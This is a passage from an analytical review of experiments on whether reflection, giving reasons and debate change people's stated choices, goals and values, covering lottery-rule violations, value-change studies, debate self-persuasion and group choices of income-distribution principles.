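Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for the second, so choosing the second breaks one of the rules. But someone who chooses the first may get nothing and then learn that the second would have paid €30. More than half of the participants broke this rule at least once. When the researchers showed 112 other people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, nobody broke it, so the way choices are laid out can evidently affect whether people follow a principle.

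Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional.

Part of the apparent conflict with the Ohio results comes from whom the researchers counted. People who never accepted a rule had no conflict to resolve when they broke it, so testing whether people revise their choices or their rules requires looking at those who accepted the rule at the start. The percentages that Herweg and colleagues report imply about 71 cases in which such people changed their choices to fit the rule, and 49 in which they dropped the rule and kept breaking it. They still changed their choices more often, but by about three to two, compared with more than three to one in Ohio.

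### Retirement savings and repeated choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, then let them reconsider answers that conflicted with standard rules of choice. On average, the revised answers were more consistent with almost all of the rules. The investments were hypothetical, and few students have thought much about their pensions, so it is not surprising that their first answers were easy to improve.

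In part of the study, as Herweg and colleagues describe it, the students saw simple lotteries alongside compound ones, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. They had earlier answered the two versions separately, and when they saw both together they tended to make their answers agree. A student might do this just because she noticed that the two descriptions refer to the same investment, without caring about the principle.

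Other experiments have let people revisit their choices without telling them about any principle. According to Herweg and colleagues, choices in these experiments also tend to become more consistent with the standard theory. So some of the people who moved towards the rules in Ohio might have done so even if nobody had mentioned the rules. An experiment could check this by showing half the participants only their choices and the other half their choices together with the rule.

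### Arguments for and against the principle

In 1974, Paul Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave people arguments about Allais's problem and let them choose again. The arguments did not persuade people to follow the independence axiom, and violating it remained the most common pattern. Economists long treated the result as evidence that people's choices reflect their real preferences, although the study had only 29 participants and no real money was at stake.

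Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Participants who had broken the principle then read Savage's argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

| First choices | Argument they read | Switched | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people broke the principle | Savage's, in favour | 32 | 28 |
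| 87 people followed the principle | Allais's, against | 33 | 54 |

The number of people breaking the principle rose from 60 to 61. The arguments may have persuaded dozens of participants, but about as many moved away from the principle as towards it. If the researchers had given arguments only to people who broke the principle, they would have reported a large shift towards it.

Savage's argument had the higher success rate, at 53% compared with 38%, but that isn't strong evidence that it is the better argument. People who found the lotteries about equally attractive might have switched on a second attempt anyway, and no group chose twice without reading an argument. Such people may have been more common among the 60 than among the 87.

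### What a changed price says about a goal

Deciding how much to pay to protect a piece of nature is closer to setting an everyday goal than choosing between lotteries is. In a typical group valuation, participants say how much they would give to protect something such as a stretch of coast. They then learn more about it, discuss it and name a new sum, either alone or as a group. Some organisers also have them discuss what matters to them in life generally. The ecological economist Jasper Kenter and his colleagues call these values "transcendental" and distinguish them from "contextual" values, which concern the worth of a particular thing in a particular situation.

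This distinction roughly matches the one between abstract ends and concrete goods, and a price measures only preferences for concrete goods. Suppose a diver offers £20 a year to protect a reef, then lowers her offer to £8 after a discussion about what she wants to leave to her grandchildren. She may care more about nature than before, but have learned that the reserve will be small or decided that fishing companies should pay. If she had instead raised her offer to £40, she might only have learned how many species live there. Participants in the Texas deliberative polls likewise offered more for renewable energy without much change in how they rated clean air.

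Asking the diver for reasons as well as prices helps, but she could give a more general reason for the same wish. A better test is to ask her to price several versions of the reserve before and after the discussion. One version could last 10 years and another 100, and some could ban diving. If she now wants the reef mainly for future generations, she should offer much more for the longer protection than she did before, and a ban on diving should lower her offer less. If these features affect her offers as they did before, the discussion has probably changed only how she explains them.

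The study would also need a comparison group that discussed the reef but not life values. Participants should name their final sums privately, because a sum the group agrees on also reflects who bargained hardest and is therefore weaker evidence about the diver's goals.

### Whether revised answers are more stable

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat revised choices as better evidence of what people want, because people make them with more information. This is convincing when someone has misread a lottery, but less so when they had no clear preference to begin with. One online participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched them all back to match the rule. This person seems to have used the rule to settle close decisions, which is more like forming a preference than discovering one. In some experiments, people also made worse choices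 after analysing their reasons.

Revised answers are often more consistent with one another, but not necessarily more stable over time. Participants in the Ohio and Bonn experiments made their revisions within a single session, which lasted about an hour in Ohio and about 90 minutes in Bonn. In Simon and colleagues' job-offer experiment, students' ratings also became more consistent as they came into line with the job each student picked, but much of that change soon faded.

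Researchers could test stability by giving people similar lotteries a month later without mentioning the rules. There is some reason to expect little lasting effect, because accepting a rule made no clear difference to people's choices even later in the same session. In Ohio, people who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of the choices that tested it, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. In Bonn, 41% of people who had accepted a rule broke it at least once, compared with 39% of those who had not.

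## Experiments on reflecting about personal goals and values

Psychologists have studied goals and values that matter more to most people than the independence principle, such as friendship, wealth and equality. Participants rate them, think about them and rate them again. Almost all of these experiments use lists of aims that are already general, so they can show people moving from one abstract end to another, but not from a specific goal, such as building a bypass, to the end behind it, such as keeping children safe. The experiments still matter for the claim that reflection uncovers people's ends, because it can only do so if those ends were reasonably settled beforehand.

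### A second chance to rate goals

The psychologist Kennon Sheldon studies why people choose goals that don't suit them. In *Optimizing free will* (2025), he recalls his surprise when many people reported pursuing life goals they neither wanted nor liked. He thinks this happens because people set goals by conscious reasoning, which often misses their deeper motives. For example, someone might say she cares most about achievement when she really values close relationships more.

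Sheldon's prediction about reflection comes from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who believed that people have an inborn sense of what is good for them, which he called the organismic valuing process. Maurer and Daukantaitė (2020), in *Revisiting the Organismic Valuing Process Theory of Personal Growth*, explain that Rogers thought people lose touch with this sense when others accept them only conditionally, and recover it when they feel accepted as they are. If he was right, people who reconsider their goals should tend to move towards intrinsic goals such as friendship and away from extrinsic ones such as fame.

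In 2003 Sheldon, Jamie Arndt and Linda Houser-Marko tested whether people shift towards intrinsic goals by asking them to remember and revise ratings they had given earlier. Sheldon, Lee and Reeve (2024), in *How people find better lifegoals*, report that people did so both when they recalled their earlier choices and when they made them again. They describe the valuing process as only a slight bias in people's thinking, so a second questionnaire is unlikely to change anyone's goals drastically.

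The recalled ratings are weaker evidence of changed goals than the revised ones. Someone who rated fame 5 but remembers rating it 4 has misremembered in a flattering way, and she may want to be famous as much as ever. If she lowers her rating to 4 when asked again, her stated goal has changed, although we can't tell why from the rating alone.

In a later experiment, published in 2019 as *Rightly Crossing the Rubicon*, Sheldon, Mike Prentice and Evgeny Osin found that people chose more intrinsic goals if they first evaluated how self-concordant the candidate goals were. A goal is self-concordant if the person would pursue it out of interest or personal conviction rather than pressure or a sense of obligation.

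People seem able to judge this kind of fit. According to Sheldon, when researchers randomly assigned people goals that did not match their measured personalities, they rated the goals as less self-concordant. But the questions in the 2019 study could also have steered participants. Asking whether a goal comes from outside pressure draws attention to a weakness of fame and popularity, which depend on other people's reactions. A comparison group that judged how achievable each goal was would help show whether people choose more intrinsic goals after any careful thought or only after thinking about pressure.

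Neither result is evidence that goals become more abstract. Someone who gave up on being famous and decided to ring her sister every Sunday would be changing as Sheldon predicts, but her new goal would be more concrete than her old one.

In Sheldon's more recent theory, the goal breakthrough model, people also move from a general question to a concrete goal. They feel dissatisfied, ask themselves what they really want, put the question aside, and later have a sudden idea. Sheldon and colleagues give the example of a rich but unhappy stockbroker who enjoys his volunteer work. After a while it occurs to him that he could become the financial director of a charitable foundation.

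Two studies published in 2023 support this sequence, but both rely on self-reports. In one, people recalled a time when they had worked out what they wanted to do in life. In the other, researchers asked participants at several points what they had been thinking. Those who reported more conscious questioning also reported more unconscious work on the problem, and then a stronger moment of insight. But the researchers in the second study told participants at the start that they would identify a breakthrough by the end, so that study is weak evidence that anyone found a better goal.

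### Four weeks of writing about values

In *Influencing value priorities and increasing well-being*, Lekes, Hope and colleagues (2012) tried to produce the shift towards intrinsic goals. They randomly assigned 113 students to reflect on either their values or the ordinary details of their lives.

Students in the values group read about the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic values, and that people who put intrinsic values first tend to be happier. They also practised telling the two kinds apart. Each student then picked two values from a list of 13 intrinsic ones, such as having close and supportive friends, and wrote for 15 to 20 minutes about why they mattered. For the next four weeks they received a weekly e-mail with quotations and a question about their chosen values. The control group read that attention to daily life makes people happier, then did matching exercises about activities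 such as cooking dinner or cleaning.

The students rated the importance of 18 long-term aspirations from 1 to 7 at the start and again after four weeks. Each student's score was their average rating for intrinsic aspirations minus their average for extrinsic ones. The mean score across both groups was 2.27 at the start and 2.39 at the end. The values group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the month of encouragement had no clear effect, on average, on what students said was important.

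Lekes and colleagues expected a change mainly among students who took the exercise seriously, and they found one. In the values group, students whose engagement was one standard deviation higher ended with priorities about 0.39 standard deviations more intrinsic, after adjusting for their initial priorities. Engagement made practically no difference in the control group.

That pattern has two explanations. Deep reflection may have changed students' priorities, or students whose priorities had changed for some other reason may have looked back on the exercise as worthwhile. The final survey measured engagement by asking students whether they had found the exercise thought-provoking, insightful, helpful and worthwhile. The researchers also coded how much students wrote in the last weekly exercise and how deeply they engaged with it, but this measure correlated only 0.20 with students' own ratings.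 Random assignment can't show which explanation is right, because students weren't assigned to different levels of engagement.

The control group spent a month thinking about concrete activities, but the questionnaire listed only general aspirations, so it could not show whether these students' goals became more concrete.

### The pull of the admirable answer

People might move towards intrinsic goals to make a good impression, since saying that one wants close friends usually looks better than saying that one wants to be rich and admired. Lekes and colleagues gave students a standard questionnaire that measures the tendency to present oneself favourably. Students with higher scores did put intrinsic values further ahead at the start, with a correlation of 0.27, but the result for engaged students remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores.

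The adjustment accounts for people who always try to make a good impression, but it accounts less well for pressure created by the exercise itself. A student who has just learned which values are intrinsic, and that happy people put them first, knows which answers the researchers would welcome, even if she doesn't normally care what others think.

Social desirability could explain the 2003 result only if people's wish to look good grew stronger between the two ratings, perhaps because they felt embarrassed by their earlier answers. If the wish stayed the same, people would exaggerate their intrinsic goals equally both times, and the ratings would not shift. An experimenter could test this by having some people revise their ratings in complete privacy and others in front of an interviewer.

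Suggestion can also make a goal feel like one's own. *Mindfully missing myself* reports an experiment in which 108 participants later mistook 46% of the intrinsic goals recommended to them for goals they had chosen themselves, compared with 33% of the extrinsic ones. Rogers would say that people absorb intrinsic goals more easily because those goals suit them, while a sceptic would say that people like to think they came up with the admirable goals. Either way, a participant can sincerely report someone else's goal as her own, which is a problem for any interviewer, human or AI, who offers suggestions.

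The same experiment tested whether mindfulness, a form of calm attention to one's own experience, helps people tell their own goals from suggested ones. Among people classed as good self-regulators, those who had practised mindfulness adopted 53% of the recommended intrinsic goals and 29% of the extrinsic ones. Poor self-regulators who had practised it adopted 44% and 40%, so whether a goal was intrinsic or extrinsic made little difference to them. Mindfulness therefore did not reliably protect people from mistaking suggested goals for their own.

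### Schwartz's values

Most other experiments in this field use the values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, where neighbouring values serve similar motives and opposite ones conflict (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022, *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*). The circle can be reduced to two dimensions, each running between two opposed groups of values.

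| Group | What its values emphasise | Main values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of others | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | One's own success and dominance | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independence and new experience | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Stability, restraint and custom | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

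The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The dimension from self-enhancement to self-transcendence is close to the scale from self-regarding to other-regarding goals, but it differs from the scale from extrinsic to intrinsic goals. For example, a banker who gives up her career to paint alone has turned away from wealth and status, but she doesn't necessarily care more about anyone else.

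People's priorities also change outside experiments, and they don't always become more generous. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin cite two studies in which MBA students came to place more importance on self-enhancement values and less on self-transcendence values during their courses. German adolescents' values shifted in the same direction over a school year. But Lekes and colleagues cite research in which students came to favour intrinsic values more while at university.

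Rogers's followers can explain the MBA students' results by saying that a competitive environment had cut the students off from their own judgement. Maurer and Daukantaitė argue similarly that when people harm their own well-being, their behaviour is a symptom of conditional acceptance, not evidence against an urge to grow. But studies of how values change can hardly count against the theory if a move towards friendship confirms it and a move towards power is blamed on interference. Its proponents need to specify in advance which conditions will produce which result.

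Ratings of abstract values can also depend on whether the question mentions a concrete case. Russo and colleagues describe an online experiment by Howes and Gifford in which people read about conflicts between protecting the environment and making money. How important they rated each value varied with details such as how soon the profit or the damage would come. Only people who rated the two values as equally important gave steady answers. Someone might therefore rank nature above money on a general questionnaire, and money above nature when considering a particular factory, without having changed her mind.

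### Asking for reasons

Values such as equality and helpfulness are popular, but people seldom have to defend them. Maio and Olson (1998) suggest in *Values as truisms* that such values resemble the belief that one should brush one's teeth. Nearly everyone accepts that belief, few have heard anyone argue against it, and most would struggle to give more than one or two arguments for it.

Maio and Olson asked undergraduates to rate self-transcendence values, write down why they considered them important or unimportant, and rate them again. Control groups wrote about why they liked or disliked various drinks. If people already had good arguments for their values, listing them should have barely changed their ratings. If they had few, they would have to make up reasons on the spot, and their new ratings might depend on what came to mind.

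| Experiment | Students | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | Whether giving reasons changes value ratings | It did |
| 2 | 138 | Whether the change disappears when people first receive arguments for their values | It did: ratings changed only without the arguments |
| 3 | 144 | Whether the effect depends on personality | It appeared across a range of individual differences |

The second experiment provides the best evidence for the theory. If writing about values changed the ratings just by drawing attention to the values, the ratings of students who had received supporting arguments should have changed too. Those ratings stayed stable, which suggests that the other students' ratings changed because they lacked such arguments.

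The direction of the change is less clear. Maio and Olson's summary states only that the ratings changed, while Russo and colleagues' review reports that reasoning made self-transcendence values more important. The idea of a loosely held value would fit better if some students had raised their ratings and others had lowered them. If nearly all had raised them, the exercise might simply have reminded students how much they admired helpfulness.

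Either result fits poorly with the common view that people who reflect keep their goals and adjust the means. Participants in the Texas electricity polls roughly matched that view, still valuing clean air and basic needs highly while changing their minds about wind farms and efficiency. However, they spent the weekend discussing power supplies and never had to justify caring about clean air, which may be part of why their values looked stable.

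People may be better able to defend policies than the values behind them, because they hear arguments about policies such as affirmative action but rarely about equality itself. Russo and colleagues describe research by Blankenship and colleagues that began from this idea. Students who read a message attacking equality came to view equality less favourably and felt less confident in their view. In a further experiment with 57 students, recalling a time when they had doubted the value of freedom lowered their confidence in it but not how favourably they saw it.

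That would be a problem for an interviewer who uses laddering. Repeatedly asking why may lead a respondent from a road he has argued about for years to a value he has never had to explain. The value would be more general, but his statement of it could be less dependable.

Reflection can also make a value harder to change. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) examined this in two experiments with 75 and 70 undergraduates. In the first, some students wrote arguments for equality and others wrote arguments against it. Both groups then read an essay attacking equality and wrote a reply. Afterwards, both rated equality as more important than a control group did, by 0.57 standard deviations according to Russo and colleagues. In the second experiment, students who only read a list of 20 reasons also resisted the attack better.

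The researchers compare this to inoculation, in which a weak dose of a disease prepares the body for a stronger one. Even students who had written against equality were better prepared to defend it. The same exercise can therefore unsettle a value at first and strengthen it later, depending on whether people come away with arguments they can reuse. Both experiments used a single question about equality, which most students presumably already supported, so they don't show that inoculation would work for a value people disagree about.

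### Twenty-five attempts to change values

Russo and colleagues reviewed 14 articles containing 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, as Schwartz defines them. Most changed how people rated their values, usually by a small to medium amount. Fourteen of the experiments aimed only to increase self-transcendence values, and several others included that aim. They show that researchers can get people to say they care more about others, but not that people move that way when left to think for themselves.

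Maio and colleagues had 175 students rank their values, then showed four groups an invented ranking attributed to their peers. Each group's ranking put a different one of Schwartz's four categories of values at the top. The students compared it with their own ranking, read an essay about why the top values mattered, and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Overall, their ratings rose for the values the researchers had promoted and fell for the opposite ones. Because researchers can use this procedure to promote either helping others or personal success, it provides little evidence about where reflection naturally leads.

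A half-hour exercise by Arieli and colleagues was just as directive. Students read scientific evidence about the benefits of caring about others, ticked kind acts they had performed, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence is important. In an experiment with 36 students, this raised self-transcendence values by about 0.53 standard deviations. In another, with 58 students, a rise of 0.43 remained after four weeks. This is some of the better evidence of lasting change in the review, but the students had spent part of the session arguing for the answer they later gave.

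Hirose, a Japanese researcher, used an exercise that promoted no single value. Participants imagined achieving each of many values and rated how much pleasure it would bring. Immediately afterwards, they rated the values as more important than before. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced the last two. Imagining success seems to have made values in general more attractive for a while but done little to settle which mattered most.

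Only two research teams in the review ran follow-ups that can show whether a change lasted. Seven of the 25 experiments did not measure values beforehand, and most used university students in laboratories. Russo and colleagues warn that researchers may have left unsuccessful experiments unpublished.

The largest effects come from the least useful sample, four people who lived in a sealed space simulator in China for 180 days. They came to care more about benevolence and less about power and universalism. Russo and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new way of life may be the most effective means of changing values. That may be true, but with only four people and no control group, the experiment can't show whether the cause was adaptation, isolation or the particular people they lived with.

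Bardi and Goodwin suggest why most changes fade. They describe values as central schemas, mental frameworks through which people notice, remember and interpret events. Someone who values ambition will remember the times hard work paid off and explain away the times it didn't. Spending an afternoon thinking about kindness may change her answers that day, but by the next morning she is interpreting events through the same values as before.

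Bardi and Goodwin propose that a value change lasts if the old value is repeatedly challenged in the same direction, as when a person moves to another country. A single occasion can be enough if the person thinks hard and connects the value to many situations in her own life, for example in a long discussion with friends. The engaged students in Lekes and colleagues' experiment fit this description, as they received a weekly reminder and related their values to their own experience. Bardi and Goodwin proposed the model to encourage research on a little-studied subject, so it is better treated as a set of predictions than as a summary of what researchers know.

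### When a new answer is a better one

A stated goal can change without improving. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 1993. Students looked at art posters and humorous posters and chose one to take home. Those who had first written down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely to choose a humorous one, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

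Wilson and his colleagues attribute this to some reasons being easier to express than others. It is easier to say why a picture of a cat is funny than why a Monet is appealing. Students who had to explain their preferences gave weight to the reasons they could put into words, and chose accordingly. At home the explanation no longer mattered, and their original taste returned.

This was a small experiment, and choosing a poster is very different from choosing a life goal. People are used to judging pictures by feeling alone, while a decision about a career involves facts that careful thought can bring out. But the explanation should apply wherever a person's real reason is hard to state. For example, a man who loves his home town but can't say why might list its good schools and low rents instead, and conclude that he would be just as happy in another town that had both.

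Maio and Olson found something similar for values, but only in some people. They compared students' value ratings with their attitudes on related issues. Among high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to suit the situation, ratings given after listing reasons predicted those attitudes less well than earlier ratings did, so the earlier ratings apparently reflected their views better. Other students' ratings predicted their attitudes as well after the exercise as before.

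Later satisfaction is a useful test because it doesn't depend on how well someone argues. Sheldon reports that people who reach self-concordant goals become noticeably happier, while those who reach other goals gain little or nothing. If so, thinking about whether a goal fits could help people choose better, even when they can't explain the fit. But people who fail to reach a self-concordant goal can end up feeling worse than before.

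In a 2010 experiment described by Lekes and colleagues, Sheldon and colleagues randomly assigned people to pursue either three intrinsic goals, such as joining a volunteer organisation, or three extrinsic ones, such as finding a way to earn extra money. Over four weeks, progress on the intrinsic goals was associated with improved well-being, while progress on the extrinsic goals was not, whatever people's initial values. This is a reason to recommend intrinsic goals, but someone who adopts one on that advice has not discovered that she already wanted it.

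These assigned intrinsic goals were also fairly concrete, such as joining a volunteer organisation or getting to know someone beyond a superficial level. Any benefit people got from them therefore did not depend on thinking more abstractly.

Reflection is most likely to improve a goal statement when it supplies something the person lacked, such as a fact about the options or a chance to notice that a goal came from someone else. It is more likely to change the statement without improving it when the person has to give reasons on demand, or when the exercise makes one answer look admirable. Suppose a man says he wants a promotion, writes about his life for 20 minutes, and then says he wants more time with his children. If three months later he is leaving work earlier, is glad of it, and still gives the same answer to someone who knows nothing about the exercise, the second statement was probably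 better. If he has gone back to applying for promotions and resents the evenings he gave up, the first statement was probably better.

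## Debates and arguments about principles

Unlike people who write about their values in private, people in a debate need reasons that will persuade others, and general ones such as fairness or the good of the town often work best. Having to argue might therefore turn people's attention to abstract ends, or it might just convince them of whatever they are arguing for.

### Arguing for a side chosen at random

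These effects are hard to separate when people choose their own side, because most already believe in it. Competitive debating avoids this problem because organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, two of them online. In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then debated for about an hour.

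The researchers questioned debaters just before and just after each debate. In one debate, the motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters judged how likely it was that a claim that favoured one side was true, such as a survey result showing British discontent with open borders. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers to these two questions. They were also asked to divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, in this case a group campaigning for free movement.

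| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that favour the motion, in percentage points | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case for the motion, in percentage points (online tournaments) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.20 |

The two groups' factual beliefs were identical at the start of the tournament, before anyone had a side. Fifteen minutes of preparing a case was enough to make their beliefs differ.

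Hearing the other side did not clearly undo the effect. None of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a modest one. The debaters had evidently listened, because the number of arguments they could think of for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. At the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, after debaters had argued about at least one other subject. The gap was still about 80% as large as straight after the debates.

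Debating did narrow a different gap, the one between debaters whose own politics matched the motion and other debaters. Before the debate, the first group gave 4.6 percentage points more credence to the facts that favoured the motion. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because many debaters had been arguing against their own politics, so nothing in the debate reinforced it. If they are right, hearing both sides brings people closer together unless they are defending one of them.

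The effects on factual beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Across all three measures, the average effect was roughly a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half the usual effect on factual beliefs, but were just as likely as others to gain confidence in their side's case.

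The experiment shows that arguing for a side moves people towards it, but nobody scored how abstract the debaters' goals were. On free movement, one side can appeal to liberty and the other to democratic control, which are about equally abstract. The donations come closest to measuring what debaters wanted. Before the debate, donations depended more on debaters' politics than on their assigned side. Debaters whose politics matched the motion gave 0.38 of a step more to its cause, while those assigned to propose it gave 0.10 more. However, the donation question came last and was the most complicated, and online debaters may have rushed it. At the two in-person tournaments, the gap between the assigned sides was 0.28.

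This is a reason for caution about exercises that ask people to argue for a value, as students did for benevolence in the study by Arieli and colleagues. Those students might have shifted toward ambition instead if they had written in praise of it.

### Scoring the reasons people give

The Discourse Quality Index is a standard way for political scientists to score what people say in a debate, and they have also used it in a trial of AI-guided reflection. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the index, which is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of good discussion, in which people justify their claims, consider the common good and respect one another.

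Coders score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. The seven scoring categories include how completely the speaker justifies the demand and how respectfully they treat counterarguments. The category most relevant to people's goals is the content of the justification, which has four codes.

- 0: the speech mentions the interests of a particular group or constituency.
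- 1: it mentions neither group interests nor the common good.
- 2a: it appeals to the common good as the greatest good for the greatest number.
- 2b: it appeals to the common good as helping the least advantaged, which is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle.

A speech can receive codes 0, 2a and 2b at once. In a 1998 House of Commons debate on policies for women, all 56 speeches that made demands mentioned a group, and many also appealed to the common good. One MP said that single parents on income support had no savings, which counted as 2b. She added that forcing carers out to work was not in society's best interests, which counted as 2a. Two coders working separately agreed 87.5% of the time on whether a speech appealed to the common good and in which form.

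Higher codes do not mean more abstract reasons, as two invented sentences about the bypass show.

| Sentence | Code | How abstract is the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "Build the bypass, because the residents of Mill Lane deserve justice." | 0, because it names a group | Abstract: justice |
| "Build the bypass, because fewer lorries would be best for the whole town." | 2a, because it appeals to the good of the town | Partly concrete: fewer lorries |

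If the residents of Mill Lane were clearly among the poorest in town, the first sentence would also receive 2b. An appeal to a principle such as liberty or keeping promises has no code of its own, so a speaker who says only that "promises matter" would receive a 1, as would one who says that the road surface is worn out.

A code of 0 does not indicate selfishness either, because the MPs who spoke up for abused women received it for mentioning those women, whether or not the MPs had anything to gain.

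### Acceptable reasons and actual goals

The index records the reasons people give in public, which may not be their real reasons. Habermas also thought speakers should be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out because coders can't observe it.

Himmelroos (2017), in *Discourse Quality in Deliberative Citizen Forums*, collected scores from four groups of citizens and from earlier research on parliaments. Politicians appealed to the common good in 31% of their speeches in public debates but in only 9% of those in private committee meetings. They may have chosen their reasons to suit the audience. But committees also deal with details of legislation that give members less occasion to talk about society as a whole, so the difference does not prove that they were insincere.

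Citizens appealed to the common good in 5% of their arguments at a forum in Belgium, 7% in Finland, 9% in Kansas and 18% at a Europe-wide deliberative poll. In Finland, where small groups discussed whether to build another nuclear power station, only 3% of arguments referred to the speaker's own interests or those of their group. The other 90% were neutral. Most people in such a discussion seem to talk about the power station itself, so it is hard to tell from their words whose interests they have in mind.

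These figures are averages for whole discussions, so they can't show whether people talk more about the common good as a discussion goes on. Researchers could compare each person's speeches in the first and last hours, coding separately how abstract the reasons are and whom they concern. They would also need to ask the same people about their goals in private, to see whether those goals had changed along with the speeches.

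### Choosing how to divide income

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's (1992) experiments, reported in *Choosing Justice*, students argued directly about principles. They ranked the principles individually, voted by secret ballot and earned money according to the result, so they had less reason to misstate what they wanted.

The researchers wanted to find out what income distribution people would consider fair if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls had argued that people in this position would make the worst-off as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that they would choose the distribution with the greatest total benefit, which the researchers represented as the highest average income. The students also considered two compromises: maximising the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, or floor, and maximising it while limiting the gap between rich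 and poor.

The booklet that students read included four possible distributions, each with five income classes. If the classes are equally large, each principle selects a different distribution.

| Principle | Lowest income | Highest income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| Highest average with a floor of $13,000 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| Highest average with a gap of no more than $15,000 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
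| Highest possible lowest income | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

In the basic version, five students ranked the four principles, read about them and had to pass a test on how they worked. Each student then made four choices alone. After each choice, they drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class, and they received $1 for every $10,000 of that income. The group then discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree on one. Larger sums depended on this decision. If the students agreed, the researchers paid them from a distribution that fitted their principle, again assigning incomes at random. If they did not agree, the researchers picked any distribution.

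Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 chose a floor and ten chose the highest average. Only one chose Rawls's principle. The floor had been the most popular principle from the start, and discussion made it more popular.

| Principle ranked first | At the start | Just before discussion | After the group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | 57% | 57% | 70% |
| Highest average | 20% | 26% | 19% |
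| Highest average with a limited gap | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Highest possible lowest income | 10% | 7% | 4% |

More students changed their minds than these totals show. Between the start and the discussion, 29% changed their first choice, and 23% changed it during the discussion and vote. Reading about the principles and choosing alone for money led more students to favour the highest average, but talking with others then reduced that support.

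Some of the last change may reflect loyalty to a decision that students had just voted for. In a version run only in Maryland, the researchers announced a floor of $9,900 without discussion or a vote. Of the 50 students, 25 ranked the floor first before the announcement and 25 did so afterwards, so being given the principle did not make it more popular. But because this version left out both discussion and voting, the comparison can't show which one made the difference elsewhere.

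All four principles were already abstract, so the experiment can't show people moving from concrete goods to abstract ends. If anything, the groups moved toward the concrete, because anyone who chose an income floor also had to name a dollar amount. The average floor in each of the three North American locations was a little over $10,000, close to the poverty line at the time.

It is also unclear how far the result reflects concern for others. A person who might end up at the bottom has a selfish reason to want a floor. One student liked the principle because "you're not going to walk away empty". Another wanted to be rich, "but I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry". Both could vote for the same floor. To separate the two motives, researchers could ask groups to choose a distribution for strangers, with the groups' own pay fixed in advance. If the groups still preferred a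 floor, they could not be trying to protect their own pay.

People's choice of principle could also depend on their situation. In a version where students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, one group decided to share everything equally. A member explained that they could trust five people to work hard but would never agree to equal shares among fifty million. The group seems to have chosen a rule only for itself, so a researcher would be wrong to take it as the members' general view of justice.

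### The same principle in Poland

The Polish researchers Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the basic experiment with students at Warsaw University. Nine of the 12 groups that agreed on a principle chose a floor, as did all 14 North American groups that took part under the same conditions. Seven other Polish groups failed to agree, whereas every North American group that needed a unanimous decision reached one. The organisers in Poland had mistakenly told groups to stop talking and vote after five minutes, and had ended the session at the first deadlock. The North American groups could return to discussion.

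The Polish students differed from the others in age, in how they paid for their studies and in their attitudes to luck and individual effort. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that similar choices from such different people support the view that an income floor is fair. However, the Polish groups set the floor at $19,733 on average, nearly twice the North American figure. A floor that high would have ruled out all four example distributions. Two societies that agree on guaranteeing a minimum income may still want very different minimums, so counting votes for "a floor" makes their goals look more alike than they are.

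### Explaining how and listing reasons

The debaters and the students dividing income had to say why a position was right. In 2013, the psychologist Philip Fernbach and his colleagues compared giving reasons with explaining how a policy works. They asked Americans for their views on policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Some then explained, step by step, how the policy would produce its effects, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Those who explained the mechanism rated their own understanding lower afterwards and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons did not moderate people's views.

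The proposed explanation was that people think they understand policies better than they do. Trying to describe how permits would reduce emissions exposes the gaps, and people who notice the gaps become less sure of their position. Someone listing reasons can say "we must protect the planet" without noticing them. If this were right, people would learn more about their position by explaining how a policy works than by identifying the value behind it. It would also be another reason to balance the why-questions in an interview with questions about how.

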